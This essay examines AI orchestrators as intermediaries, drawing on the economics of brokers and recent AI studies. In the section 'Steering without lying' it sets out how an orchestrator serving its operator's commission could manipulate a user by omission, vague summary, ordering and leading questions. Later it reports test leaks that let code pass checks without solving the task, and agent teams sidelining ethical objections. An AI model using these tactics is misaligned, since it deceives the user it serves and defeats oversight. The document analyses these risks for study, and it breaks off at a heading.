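On the other hand, O's position can be copied much faster. A rival to a well-connected banker needs years to build up the same contacts, but U could set up a second orchestrator with the same four subagents in an afternoon. Individual models also don't stay in place for long, because their makers keep replacing them. Any lasting power from O's position is more likely to go to the company that runs O than to the model inside it.

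The effort of switching protects that company. Suppose U would need eight hours to reconnect her accounts to a different orchestrator and explain how she likes things done, and she expects to use it for a year. She would save time overall only if the new orchestrator saved her more than 40 minutes a month. O can therefore take up to 40 minutes a month more of her time than a rival would and still keep her.

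O is also harder to replace because of what it remembers. After a few months, it may have notes on which clauses U always refuses, which suppliers let her down and what her boss wants to see on the first page. A rival would start without them. In Emerson's terms, the notes make it harder for U to get the same thing elsewhere, so she grows more dependent on O even if it gets no better at reviewing contracts. How long that lasts depends on who holds the notes. If they are in a text file on U's computer, a different model can read them in seconds, which is far easier than taking over a retiring estate agent's 20 years of contacts. If they are on the servers of the company that runs O, in a form U can't export, leaving gets harder every month.

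Routers might strengthen a position in a less obvious way. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes a router's task as sending each request to the cheapest model that is likely to answer it adequately, so the router must predict how well each model would do. If its developer trains it to do this on records of past requests, those records contain only the answers of the models it chose, not the answers the other models would have given.

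An early mistake can then become permanent. Suppose model N handles 90% of a certain kind of request well and model M only 85%, at the same price. In a trial of 20 requests each, M happens to succeed on 18 and N on 16. The router therefore rates M higher and sends it everything. Ten thousand requests later, M's recorded success rate is about 85%, which is correct. N's is still 80%, because N has received no requests since the trial. A new router trained on those records will choose M as well.

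The developer could break this loop by sending some requests to other models at random, but when those models are expensive, this uses up much of the saving from using cheap ones. By Elbakoury and colleagues' formula, if the strongest model costs 25 times as much per request as the cheapest, sending everything to the cheapest gives a 25-fold saving. Sending 2% of requests to the strongest model reduces that to about 17-fold, and sending 5% reduces it to about 11-fold. An operator who watches only average quality might see no reason to pay for this. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99% of the time overall but wrong on every question in one critical group, such as one type of question about drug interactions.

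This loop is plausible but not yet established. New models appear every few weeks, which forces developers to run new trials and makes old records less useful. Outside benchmarks would also give N another chance. The loop mainly benefits M's maker. It gives the router's operator more power only if the records are valuable and rivals can't collect similar ones, for example because nobody else sees as many requests.

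### Bridge accounts on Moltbook

Somebody designed all the links discussed so far. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, let researchers see what positions in the network agents take up when they can post wherever they like. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from the forum's first 12 days, written by 15,083 accounts in 759 communities.

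They connected two accounts if both had posted in the same community, kept the stronger connections and calculated each account's betweenness. Few accounts could serve as bridges, because 88% of those that posted did so in only one community. One account, CooperK_bot, had twice the betweenness of the next and more than five times that of the third. Six of the ten accounts with the highest betweenness were not among the ten with the most connections.

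The data from Price and colleagues don't establish their suggestion that the top two accounts "uniquely mediate cross-community information flow". Two accounts that post in the same community may never read each other, so CooperK_bot may never have carried an idea from one community to another. High betweenness also doesn't make an account critical, as the advice network of the 21 managers shows. Because the posts were public, an agent that wanted to know what another community was discussing could read them itself, and had no obvious reason to depend on CooperK_bot. The study did not measure whether any account gained power from its position.

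It also found that early accounts seemed to have an advantage that grew with time. The quarter of accounts that posted earliest received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, while the last quarter received 1.9. A few extremely popular accounts created much of this gap, but the medians, 21 and 1, are also far apart. However, early accounts had more days to collect votes, and the comparison doesn't correct for that. They may also have had more capable owners. Some of the accounts may not have belonged to agents, because the site had little or no way to check whether a person was typing.

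Twelve days would in any case be too short to tell whether the bridge accounts kept their places. For half of all accounts, the first and last post or comment were less than two and a half minutes apart.

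## How much do intermediaries keep for themselves?

An intermediary's power over a deal does not determine how much it earns. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, a single critical intermediary gets a third of the surplus, but only because the model assumes an equal split. A real intermediary might be able to demand far more. Part of what an intermediary keeps covers the cost of its service, and the rest is rent, which it gets because of its position. Rent is hard to separate from payment for work except in laboratory experiments, where intermediaries do no work and everything they keep is rent.

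### A game of posted prices

In *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2014), intermediaries set their own prices. Two parties want to make a deal worth a known amount, say 100, but can reach each other only through intermediaries, who all post their prices at the same time. The deal goes through the path with the lowest total price. Only the intermediaries on that path are paid, and the two parties, who set no price, keep whatever is left. If the lowest total is more than 100, the deal falls through and nobody earns anything.

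An equilibrium is a set of prices at which no intermediary could earn more by changing its own price alone. It is efficient if the deal goes ahead. Choi and colleagues proved that every network has at least one efficient equilibrium, and that in every efficient equilibrium the intermediaries together take either the whole surplus or none of it.

Suppose U can get her contract review only through O, and the review creates a surplus of 100. If O charges 80, it could raise its price to 81, and U would still accept because 19 is better than nothing. O has the same reason to raise any price below 100, so it ends up charging 100.

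Suppose a second orchestrator, P, offers the same review. If both charge 40, each gets the job half the time and earns 20 on average. If O charged 39 instead, it would get the job every time and earn 39. P could then charge 38, and so on down to zero, because the model's intermediaries have no costs. If O and P had the same running costs, the price would stop falling at about the level of those costs, which would pay for the service and leave no rent.

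A second path protects U less reliably when it has several intermediaries. Suppose O and P each depend on a different data service, and all four set their own prices. If P and its data service both charge 100, neither can win the job by cutting its own price, because the other's price already uses up the whole surplus. O and its data service can then charge 50 each and take the whole surplus, even though U has two separate paths and no intermediary is critical. All four charging nothing is also an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two to expect, or how two critical intermediaries on the same path would divide the 100.

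### Students as intermediaries

Choi and colleagues ran the game with 156 students at University College London in 2012 to find out which equilibrium people choose. Each session lasted 60 rounds. In every round, the computer randomly assigned the students new positions, picked two parties who needed to reach each other and announced a surplus of 100 tokens, worth about £1.67.

Some students played in rings of four, six or ten people, where there are always two routes between any two people. Others played in a ring of six hubs, each linked to two outer parties, played by the computer, who could reach everyone else only through that hub. The table shows the intermediaries' share of the surplus from completed deals in the last 20 rounds.

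| Network | Intermediaries between the two parties | Share of surplus taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of four | One on each of two paths | About 5% |
| Rings of six and ten | Competing paths, none critical | 10–20% |
| Ring with hubs | Competing paths, none critical | About 28% |
| Ring with hubs | Competing paths plus one or two critical intermediaries | 62–83% |
| Ring with hubs | Two critical intermediaries in a row | About 96% |
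| Ring with hubs | One critical intermediary | 99% |

Deals went ahead every time in the rings and about 95% of the time in the network with hubs, so the students rarely set prices too high for a deal to go through. Over the 60 rounds, total prices fell where nobody was critical and rose where everybody was, moving closer to the theorem's extremes.

In the network with hubs, the intermediaries' share rose from about 28% to at least 62% when one of the parties could be reached only through a particular hub, even though paths still competed for the rest of the way. The critical intermediaries, those that every path had to go through, collected 67–80% of everything charged. In one arrangement, the critical intermediary charged about 50 on average. Beyond it the path split into a short branch, where one person charged about 24, and a long branch, where three people charged about 8 each. The total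 was about 74 either way, and the critical intermediary got about two thirds of it even though the two branches were competing closely.

The exact division is uncertain because there were only 10 to 25 deals for each arrangement. The setting may also partly explain the 99% figure. People usually give away more when an experimenter lets them divide a sum however they like, and Choi and colleagues suggest that the students felt their position entitled them to the money. Whenever an intermediary was critical, at least one of the two parties was a computer program, which may have made it easier to take everything, but the students behaved no differently when the other party was a person.

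### When nobody knows what the deal is worth

O would rarely know exactly how much a review is worth to U. In a second experiment, at the University of Essex in 2013, the intermediaries also set their prices without knowing the value of the deal. The computer drew that value at random between 1 and 100, and the deal fell through if the total price was higher.

A single critical intermediary now has a reason to limit its price. At a price of p, the deal goes ahead with a probability of roughly (100 − p)/100, so the intermediary earns p × (100 − p)/100 on average, which is highest when p is 50. With n intermediaries in a row, each would charge 100/(n + 1) by the same reasoning. Six of them would charge about 14 each, or 86 in total, and only about one deal in seven would go ahead. Together they would earn about 12 tokens a round, compared with 25 for a single intermediary. Each of the six has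 a reason to charge that much because the others bear most of the loss when a deal fails.

The students charged less than this, especially when there were few of them, but the share of deals that went ahead still fell from 65% with one intermediary to 53% with two, 36% with four and 25% with six. A user could therefore be worse off with several modest charges than with one large one. For example, Subagent D might hand parts of its security check to other companies' agents, which might do the same, and each company would add its own charge. A company that owned the whole chain would have a reason to charge less in total. Choi and colleagues note that this was an argument against splitting up Microsoft during its antitrust case.

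Being critical also had less effect on prices in this version. Where there were competing paths, critical intermediaries charged about the same as the other intermediaries on the shorter path. The finding that critical intermediaries collect most of the money may therefore depend on everyone knowing what the deal is worth.

### Agencies between workers and employers

Staffing agencies do a good deal of work for their margin. *Three's a Crowd?* (Bidwell and Fernandez-Mateo, 2008) describes how a temporary-work agency screens and hires the worker, pays the wages and handles the taxes, while the client directs the work. The agency is usually the legal employer, so it also takes on obligations that the client wants to avoid, and clients commonly pay extra for this. If an agency charges $60 an hour and pays the worker $40, then, not all of the $20 difference is economic rent.

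A margin also doesn't show who is paying for it. *Who pays the price of brokerage?* (Fernandez-Mateo, 2007) argues that staffing agencies can pass price pressure from one side to the other. Suppose the client insists on paying $55. The agency can accept a margin of $15, or it can cut the worker's pay to $35 and keep its $20. In the second case, the margin alone would show no change. If U demanded a lower price, the company behind O could similarly keep its margin by giving her work to cheaper subagents.

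Agencies in Argentina must register which company each temporary worker goes to. *Paying Outsourced Labor*, by Drenik, Jäger and colleagues, uses these records to compare the pay of temporary and regular staff at the same workplaces. Some companies pay their regular staff more than other companies would pay the same people. Where this premium was 10%, temporary workers got a premium of only 4.9% on average. Each premium is measured against what low-wage companies pay the same kind of staff, temporary or regular. The 5.1-point gap is therefore not the agency's fee, though it could easily be mistaken for it.

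The study doesn't show who kept the difference. The agency may have taken some of it, but the client may also have paid less for workers with little bargaining power. The data did not include occupations, so the jobs may also have differed. The limited evidence points mostly to the clients. After accounting for who the workers were and where they worked, Drenik and colleagues found that people earned about 13% less in temporary jobs than in regular ones. Leading agencies told the researchers that they charged about 1.5–2% of the wage. If so, their fees are far too small to explain the gap, though agencies have an obvious reason to understate them.

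### What the client paid and what the worker received

Measuring an intermediary's share directly requires knowing both what one side paid and what the other received. *Brokers and the Earnings of Female Sex Workers in India* (Brady, Biradavolu and Blankenship, 2015) uses both figures for the women's most recent clients, taken from a large survey in the state of Andhra Pradesh, along with in-depth interviews. It tests two opposite predictions, that a broker's connections would raise a woman's pay and that the broker would exploit her.

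Women who worked with a broker received significantly less for their last client. They saw more clients in a week but did not earn significantly more in total. Much of the pay gap seemed to come from the women's lack of control over the prices clients paid. Brady and colleagues found no evidence that the brokers provided valuable services in return, and concluded that their results supported the exploitation hypothesis.

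This is the strongest field evidence of rent among these studies of labour, but it compares women who had brokers with women who didn't. Women with few other ways to find clients may be more likely to use brokers, and might have earned less anyway. A survey could also miss services such as protection from violent clients. On the other hand, finding more clients is a service, and the women who received it did more work for about the same money.

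*Peer Outreach Work as Economic Activity*, which looked at an HIV-prevention programme in the same state, found that brokers typically took 30–50% of what clients paid. Some of these brokers were the programme's own outreach workers, who were sex workers themselves. The programme had assigned each of them 50 to 60 women to support, which unintentionally gave them the contacts a broker needs, and they earned commissions by connecting some of those women with clients.

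### Bond dealers and the price of speed

American states and cities borrow by issuing municipal bonds. There are more than 1.5 million different ones, and most rarely change hands, so an investor who wants to sell usually goes through a dealer. *Dealer Networks* (Li and Schürhoff, 2019) used regulators' records of 72 million trades between 1998 and 2012 to trace bonds from one dealer to the next. Between 10 and 30 highly connected dealers handled most of the business, and more than 2,000 others handled the rest.

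The central dealers charged markups up to twice as high as those of dealers at the edge of the network. The difference was 0.4–0.7% of a bond's face value, or $40 to $70 on a $10,000 bond, which equals several months of interest.

Some of this markup pays for speed. Central dealers were more likely to buy a bond outright, while other dealers more often made the seller wait until they had found a buyer. Central dealers also tended to resell their bonds sooner, and more often directly to an investor. The higher markup doesn't seem to be compensation for risk, even though the price of a bond bought outright may drop before the dealer can resell it. Li and Schürhoff found that central dealers did not systematically handle riskier bonds and were less likely to lose money on a trade.

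Whether the speed is worth the price depends on the investor. Someone who needs the money today may be willing to pay an extra $70, while someone who could have waited a week may have paid it only because they didn't know about a cheaper dealer. The trading records don't show what the investors knew. American rules require markups to be fair and reasonable, but Dougal, Rettl and Yakimenko (2025), in *Dealer Quid Pro Quo in the Municipal Bond Market*, point out that trading is opaque enough for hidden costs to build up anyway.

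### A test for rent in Indonesia

In *Intermediation as Rent Extraction*, Farboodi, Jarosch and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to distinguish payment for speed from rent. In their model, some traders are tougher negotiators than others. A tough trader can buy something it has no use for, just because it can resell it for more than the original owner could. These traders become the intermediaries, although they don't find buyers any faster and nobody else is better off for their involvement.

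Under both explanations, intermediaries buy low and sell high, and buyers pay more when they buy from a well-connected intermediary. The explanations differ on the price people get when they sell to one. If well-connected intermediaries are mainly faster, sellers should get a better price, because a sale to one of them creates more surplus. If they are mainly tougher, sellers should get a worse price.

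Indonesian banks lend each other money overnight to meet the central bank's reserve requirements. The lender is the seller, and the interest rate is the price. In about 360,000 loans from 2006 to 2017, lenders got a worse price from well-connected borrowers. The annual rate was 0.12 percentage points lower when the borrower was in the quarter of banks with the highest betweenness than when it was in the lowest quarter. Borrowers also paid 0.10 points more to lenders in the highest quarter, as both explanations predict. These differences are small, since 0.12 points on a loan of $7 million, roughly the average, comes to about $23 a night.

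Traders told Farboodi and colleagues that about 95% of the lending went through licensed brokers, who reveal the banks' names only after the two sides have agreed on a rate. This makes it less likely that well-connected banks pay less because they are safer borrowers, although the loans are unsecured and a lender may sometimes guess who is asking.

In the abstract of their 2025 version, Farboodi and colleagues call the prices "uniquely consistent" with their theory, which is a little too strong. Their test compares a world where intermediaries only extract rent with one where they only speed up trade, but well-connected banks presumably both bargain harder and trade faster, as they acknowledge in the 2018 version. The result is good evidence that well-connected banks have more bargaining power, but it doesn't show that they provide no service. Well-connected intermediaries also don't always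 charge more. Farboodi and colleagues cite research on another American securities market in which central dealers charged less than those at the edge.

In their model, technology that makes trading easier leads more traders to become intermediaries, even though everyone can find a partner more quickly. An intermediary takes less from each customer but meets customers more often, and the second effect is larger. Traders also spend more on bargaining skills that add nothing to the total surplus. Within a certain range, faster trading makes everyone worse off on average. The model assumes that people meet trading partners at random, so it fits a market of agents haggling with strangers better than it fits O and its four fixed subagents.

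### What would have to be true of an orchestrator

O's position produces rent only if somebody collects it. As far as anyone knows, O has no use for money, but the company that runs it does. If U pays a fixed monthly fee, O's position brings in nothing extra when she has a valuable contract to review. The fee may still contain some rent, but O can't raise it from one job to the next. A commission on each transaction, like the one Meta plans for Muse, is much closer to the prices in the London experiment. O's company could also earn money from waste. If it bills U by the token at a profit, it earns more when O uses twice as many tokens as it needs, whereas the extra tokens are only a loss if U runs the model on her own computer.

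U must also be unable to leave without losing something. O is critical between U and subagent C, but U only needs a contract review, which doesn't have to come from C. If another company sells an equally good one, O's company can overcharge her only by about as much as switching would cost her. The 99% figure would apply only if no other review were available and she would pay almost everything it was worth rather than go without.

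Even with a rival available, the 5% from the ring of four may be too optimistic. In the experiment, the computer added up the prices on every path and chose the cheapest. U would have to do this herself, and she might not see all the prices. If O's company takes a commission from the supplier, the supplier may well raise its price to cover it. The commission never appears on U's bill, so she could compare orchestrators' fees without noticing it.

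## How can an intermediary shape what others know?

O's company earns a commission only if U signs a contract. If O served that interest, it could push her towards signing without writing anything false.

### Steering without lying

Suppose D finds that the supplier lost customer data last year. O could leave this out of its report to U. If C writes that the supplier raised its prices by 40% for two of its last three customers, O could summarise this as "prices may vary". O could also open the report by describing a discount and put the liability clause on the last page, which U may never reach.

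The other two methods work earlier, by controlling what gets asked. O could ask B to "confirm that the liability clause is standard in the industry" when U needs to know what the clause could cost her. B could truthfully say yes even if the clause could ruin her. O could also avoid asking anyone what rival suppliers charge.

Giving U access to the original answers would expose only some of these methods. She could discover the omission and the vague summary by comparing the report with what D and C wrote, and she can see the order in the report itself. But B's full answer would match what O told her, because O steered B through the question it asked. The original answers also wouldn't reveal a question that O never asked.

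The order also matters to AI readers. Wu and Gartner cite research from 2024 in which language models made poor use of information in the middle of a long text. If O reads four answers in a row, it may give less weight to the second and third, even though nobody intended this.

### What an interested adviser can credibly say

If U suspects that O wants her to sign, she can discount what it tells her. Economists study this situation with models of "cheap talk", in which an informed adviser sends messages for free and the other side can't check them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a graduate course at MIT, works through a simple version of it.

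Suppose U has to decide what share of her orders to give this supplier. The right share is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only O knows it. O wants her to choose a share that is higher than the right one by b, and U knows b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the share U chooses and the share that side prefers.

If b is 0.1, O can't credibly report the exact share. When the right share was 0.3, O would say 0.4 if U believed it. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, O would add another 0.1, and so on. A vaguer message can survive, though. Suppose O says only whether the right share is below or above some cutoff x. U then picks the middle of the range, which is x/2 or (1 + x)/2. For both messages to be credible, O must be indifferent between them when the right share is exactly x. Its favourite choice, x + b, must then lie halfway between U's two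 choices:

x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], so x = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. U gives the supplier 15% of her orders if O says "below 0.3" and 65% if O says "above 0.3". O can't credibly use a third message, because each range must be 4b (here 0.4) longer than the one below it, and three such ranges don't fit between 0 and 1. The lower range shrinks as b grows. Once b reaches 0.25, that range disappears and nothing O says is informative. Even when b is small, there is another equilibrium in which U ignores O and O has no reason to say anything meaningful.

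U's suspicion makes her choices less accurate. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.29 without any advice and 0.18 with the two credible messages. If she did whatever O recommended, she would choose a share about 0.1 too high every time, so her error would be only 0.1. O would also prefer this. A user who completely trusts a slightly biased orchestrator can therefore do better than one who recognizes the bias, which may help such a bias persist. Blind trust is worse than ignoring O only when b is above about 0.29, but a trusting user is unlikely to know how large b is.

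O's bias does less damage when the truth can take only a few values. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the truth must be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. If it is 0 and b is 0.1, O would like U to choose 0.1. The honest answer is 0.1 below that target, while the smallest possible exaggeration, 0.25, is 0.15 above it, so O tells the truth. By this logic, U can rely more on O's answer to "Does the contract cap price increases?" than to "How risky is this contract?", because O can always distort the answer to the second question slightly.

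A commission on signatures creates a more serious conflict, because O then has a reason to get U to sign, whatever the truth is. If her only choice is whether to sign this contract, she can learn nothing from what O says about it. Comparisons between options can still inform her. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who earns the same from either. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are all drawn at random between 0 and 1. Without advice, the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says which good is better, the buyer buys two thirds of the time, and both sides gain. O could tell U which of two suppliers is better in the same way, provided both pay its company the same. If one paid more, O would have a reason to name that one.

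### Advice that passes through an intermediary

An orchestrator usually has to learn the facts from its subagents first. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies chains in which an adviser's message passes through one or more intermediaries, all of whom may want to influence the final decision. If nobody in the chain chooses messages at random, intermediaries can't convey more information than direct communication would. Under the same condition, their order makes no difference, and making one of them more biased never increases the information that gets through.

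*Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) gives an example in which an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can credibly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". If the adviser has to go through an intermediary with a bias of 0.8, the decision-maker learns nothing. On hearing "below 0.3", the intermediary expects the truth to be 0.15 and would like the final choice to be 0.95, so it passes on "above 0.3" instead, and the decision-maker anticipates this. By the same calculation, an intermediary would pass on both messages faithfully if its bias were no more than 0.25 in either direction. Misreporting would shift the choice by 0.5, between 0.15 and 0.65, which would bring it no closer to what the intermediary wants.

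In the contract review, a biased orchestrator can therefore do less harm when it knows less. Suppose C is honest and O has a bias of 0.1. If C gives O the exact truth, O can credibly pass on only the two messages, and U's typical error is 0.18. If C tells O only which quarter of the scale the truth lies in, O has no reason to misreport the quarter, and U's typical error falls to 0.07. This only works if O can't read the contract itself, and it withholds details that an honest O would have used well.

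Ambrus and colleagues also show that two intermediaries with a bias of 0.8 can do what one cannot, if the adviser writes to both and both write to the decision-maker. When their messages differ, the decision-maker assumes the truth is 0 and acts on that, which is the outcome both intermediaries like least, so neither gains by misreporting alone. They could still gain by misreporting together, and a user who ignored the disagreement would lose the protection.

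An intermediary's bias can improve communication. In *Communication via a strategic mediator*, Ivanov (2010) proved that for any conflict of interest between an adviser and a decision-maker, some self-interested intermediary serves the decision-maker as well as the best impartial one would. Formulas from Ambrus and colleagues show how this can work when the adviser has a bias of 0.3, too large for any direct message to be credible, and the intermediary wants a choice 0.1 lower than the truth.

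In equilibrium, the adviser says whether the truth is below or above 0.2. The intermediary always passes on "below", but changes "above" to "below" 37.5% of the time. The decision-maker therefore can't be sure that "below" is true, so she responds to it by choosing 0.4 instead of 0.1. After "above", she chooses 0.6. Admitting a low value now hurts the adviser much less, so the adviser is willing to do it. Alonso (2022) points out that such gains come from the noise. Ivanov's (2014) *Beneficial mediated communication in cheap talk* gives a condition under which mediation helps even though direct talk would be useless.

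The gain in this example is small, with the decision-maker's typical error falling from 0.29 to 0.27. It also requires everyone to know everyone else's bias and to settle on this particular equilibrium. If U's subagents have no stake in her decision, there is no conflict for a mediator to ease. The result is more relevant when one of the agents belongs to the supplier and answers questions about the supplier's product. An orchestrator biased slightly against the supplier might then learn more than a neutral one, but building one with exactly the right bias seems unrealistic.

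### Estate agents who sell their own houses

Researchers can test whether real intermediaries exploit what their clients don't know by studying estate agents. An agent usually knows better than the seller what a house could fetch, but receives only a small part of any increase. If an agent personally keeps 1.5% of the price, and waiting two more weeks would bring in another $10,000, the agent would earn an extra $150 for two weeks of viewings. The agent therefore has a reason to tell the client that the current offer is as good as it will get. An agent selling their own house would lose far more by accepting too early.

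Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared real estate agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes. They used nearly 100,000 home sales in the suburbs of Chicago, including more than 3,000 in which the agent owned the home. After accounting for the homes' recorded features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more (about $11,000 on a $300,000 house) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

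But real-estate agents may own nicer homes. A database might record three bedrooms and a garage but not a new kitchen. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used the text of the listings to fill such gaps. Without the text, they found about the same premium as earlier research. An earlier version, *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018), put it at 3–4% in both Phoenix and Atlanta. The premium dissipated once they included the text. They concluded that earlier studies had mistaken differences between the homes for evidence that agents exploited their clients.

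This objection is serious but may go too far. Agents write the listings, so if they describe their own homes more carefully than their clients', part of the premium comes from that effort, and comparing homes with similar listings would hide it. A nicer kitchen also doesn't obviously explain the extra 9.5 days, which fit better with an owner holding out for a higher offer, though agents may just be in less of a hurry to move than their clients.

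The 3.7% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of clients' losses than as a measurement. Even if all of it came from bad advice, the sales records wouldn't show what the agents told their clients. The agents could have hidden offers, understated the house's value or just recommended accepting an offer.

### What orchestrators tell their subagents

When the intermediary is an AI, researchers can read the messages it sends. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as orchestrators give each subagent the information it needs and nothing else. The models had no incentive to get this wrong.

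Each of the 110 scenarios describes two to six subagents and gives the model 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. One piece is a distractor, such as advice on how to format instructions, which is useful to the orchestrator but not to any subagent. In one version of the task, the model lists which pieces each subagent should get, and in the other it writes the instructions. It passes only if every subagent gets everything it needs and nothing more.

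The 33 models passed 17.2% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, passing 62.0% of the time. Two models from the later GPT-5.6 series passed only 42.7% and 35.7% of the time, so newer models aren't always better at this. Most companies' best models also did worse at writing instructions than at making lists. They could identify what a subagent needed but still fail to write instructions that respected it.

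The table shows results from the listing task for four companies' best models. A leak is one subagent receiving one piece of information it shouldn't have, so a single scenario can contain several leaks.

| Model | Passed | Distractor leaks per 100 scenarios | Other leaks per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 2.3 | 46.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 38.2 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 42.3 | 45.9 |
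| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 24.1 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.5 was very good at keeping the distractor out, but about once every two scenarios it gave subagents information meant for other subagents. Claude and Gemini almost never did this. Such leaks are potentially more harmful than passing on the distractor. Sun and colleagues give the example of an orchestrator that shows a programming agent the private tests meant for the agent that reviews its work. The programming agent can then write code that passes those tests without solving the problem. In the contract review, O might tell B that U's boss wants to sign this week. B doesn't need to know that to interpret the law, and it could bias B's answer.

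Gemini's low score must come mostly from omissions, because it failed 80 of every 100 scenarios and leaks can account for at most 25 of those failures. Omissions were common across models. When several subagents needed the same background, the models left it out 12–39% of the time for the subagents doing the work and 17–45% of the time for those reviewing it, depending on how the team was arranged. The reviewers went without it more often in nine of the ten arrangements. This is worrying because a reviewer who doesn't know that U means to resell the service can't notice that B overlooked it.

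Sun and colleagues wrote the answer key themselves, and some of their decisions about who needs what are debatable. In the writing task, the scoring program looks for distinctive phrases from each piece of information, so it can fail a model for a good paraphrase. They also didn't run the subagents. Many of the leaks may have been harmless, and some subagents might have worked out the missing background or asked for it. The results show that orchestrators often distribute information badly, but not how often this leads to a wrong answer.

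### What gets lost on the way back

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a subagent can pause and message the orchestrator when something goes wrong. The message contains a status report, a request, and key results from the subagent's tools as evidence.

In one case, a subagent had to find the estimate of Greenland's 2020 population that Wikipedia gave at the start of 2021, but it kept finding later figures. It reported this to the orchestrator along with its search results and asked for access to old versions of the page. The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to retrieve those versions, and the subagent found the right number.

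Feng and colleagues removed one part of the message at a time to learn which mattered most, and ran the system on GAIA2, a set of digital-assistant tasks whose circumstances change along the way. Success fell each time, and most when they removed the evidence. They attribute this to the orchestrator no longer being able to judge whether a subagent's report was reliable. Each result averages only two runs, so the ranking of the three parts is tentative.

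This is in tension with the earlier result that a biased O does less harm when C gives it only a rough answer. An orchestrator that aims to do its task correctly needs evidence to catch its subagents' mistakes, but one with another aim can use the same details to tailor a misleading report. U would want to give the first kind more information and the second less, but she may not know which kind she has. The experiment also measured whether the orchestrator completed its tasks, not how much evidence reached the user. O could read all of C's evidence, use it well and still pass on only a conclusion that U can't check.

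Losses add up when a finding passes through several summaries. Suppose D hands part of the security check to another agent. That agent summarises its findings for D, D summarises them for O, and O summarises them for U. If each summary keeps a given detail 90% of the time, independently of the others, the detail reaches U 73% of the time. Real losses are probably less random. A summary may keep "the supplier encrypts customer data" but drop "except in backups", leaving a clear, unqualified statement that is false.

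Wu and Gartner argue that any compression distorts, so the designer can only choose which distortions to accept. They also distinguish summaries that replace the original from summaries that leave the original in storage. If D keeps the full findings in a file, O can go back to them when U asks about backups. If D has overwritten them, someone has to repeat the check to recover the exception.

### Compression or manipulation?

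An orchestrator has to leave things out of its reports, since a report containing everything would save the user no work. An omission is manipulation if the orchestrator would have included the finding had it pointed the other way. Suppose it leaves out a contract clause that lets the supplier raise prices. That is manipulation if it would have reported a clause that lets the user demand lower prices, but not if it would have left out that clause too.

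U can't tell from the report, because it contains only one of the two cases. The wording doesn't help much either, because the biased adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model never says anything false. It says "above 0.3" only when that is true, and an honest adviser with little space might say the same. A report can be vague because of a conflict of interest or because of a 200-word limit.

Catching a single omission doesn't establish that an orchestrator is biased. Suppose an honest orchestrator misses a price clause in 10% of reports, a biased one hides it in 90%, and one orchestrator in 20 is biased. If U discovers that O left out such a clause, the probability that O is biased rises from 5% to only 32%, because honest orchestrators are much more common. A second omission, in a different contract, would raise it to 81%.

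That calculation assumes that an honest orchestrator's mistakes are independent. If O tends to drop whatever comes last, and suppliers usually put their price clauses at the end, O will make the same innocent mistake across contracts. To rule this out, U would have to move the clause to the front and see whether O still left it out.

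## What have experiments with AI orchestrators found?

U has only one contract and one report, but researchers can run the same orchestrator hundreds of times and change one thing at a time. So far they have mostly changed the subagents or what the subagents read. We therefore know a good deal about orchestrators that make mistakes or have been misled, but very little about orchestrators that serve an interest other than the user's.

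### When nobody means any harm

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single AI model with teams of copies of it. They used 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. Ten were based on cases that American federal agencies had brought against companies, and required a business proposal. The other two required software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the news task, fake articles attracted more views, so a program that maximised views would recommend them.

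With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics, although nobody in the main experiment had told any agent to behave badly. In a blinded check, human raters gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused more requests, and the AI grader gave refusals perfect ethics scores, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals.

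Dividing the work seems to have caused much of it. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering the ethics of the proposal. Agents with a broader view raised objections by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation even though its own algorithm was more balanced.

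These are errors, since no outsider interfered and no agent had a separate goal. But they tend to favour the goal over constraints, because every assignment is likely to mention the goal, while a constraint that applies to the whole job is easy to leave out. If U asks O to help her "close this deal by Friday", O may tell all four subagents about the deadline without telling any of them that she can't afford a price rise.

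The orchestrator may not be the cause of this. Shen and colleagues tried 90 team structures, with and without a central manager, and found that the structure made little difference and the choice of model mattered more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for business proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for news. The two OpenAI models they tried showed no general gap, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone.

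### One dangerous subagent out of four

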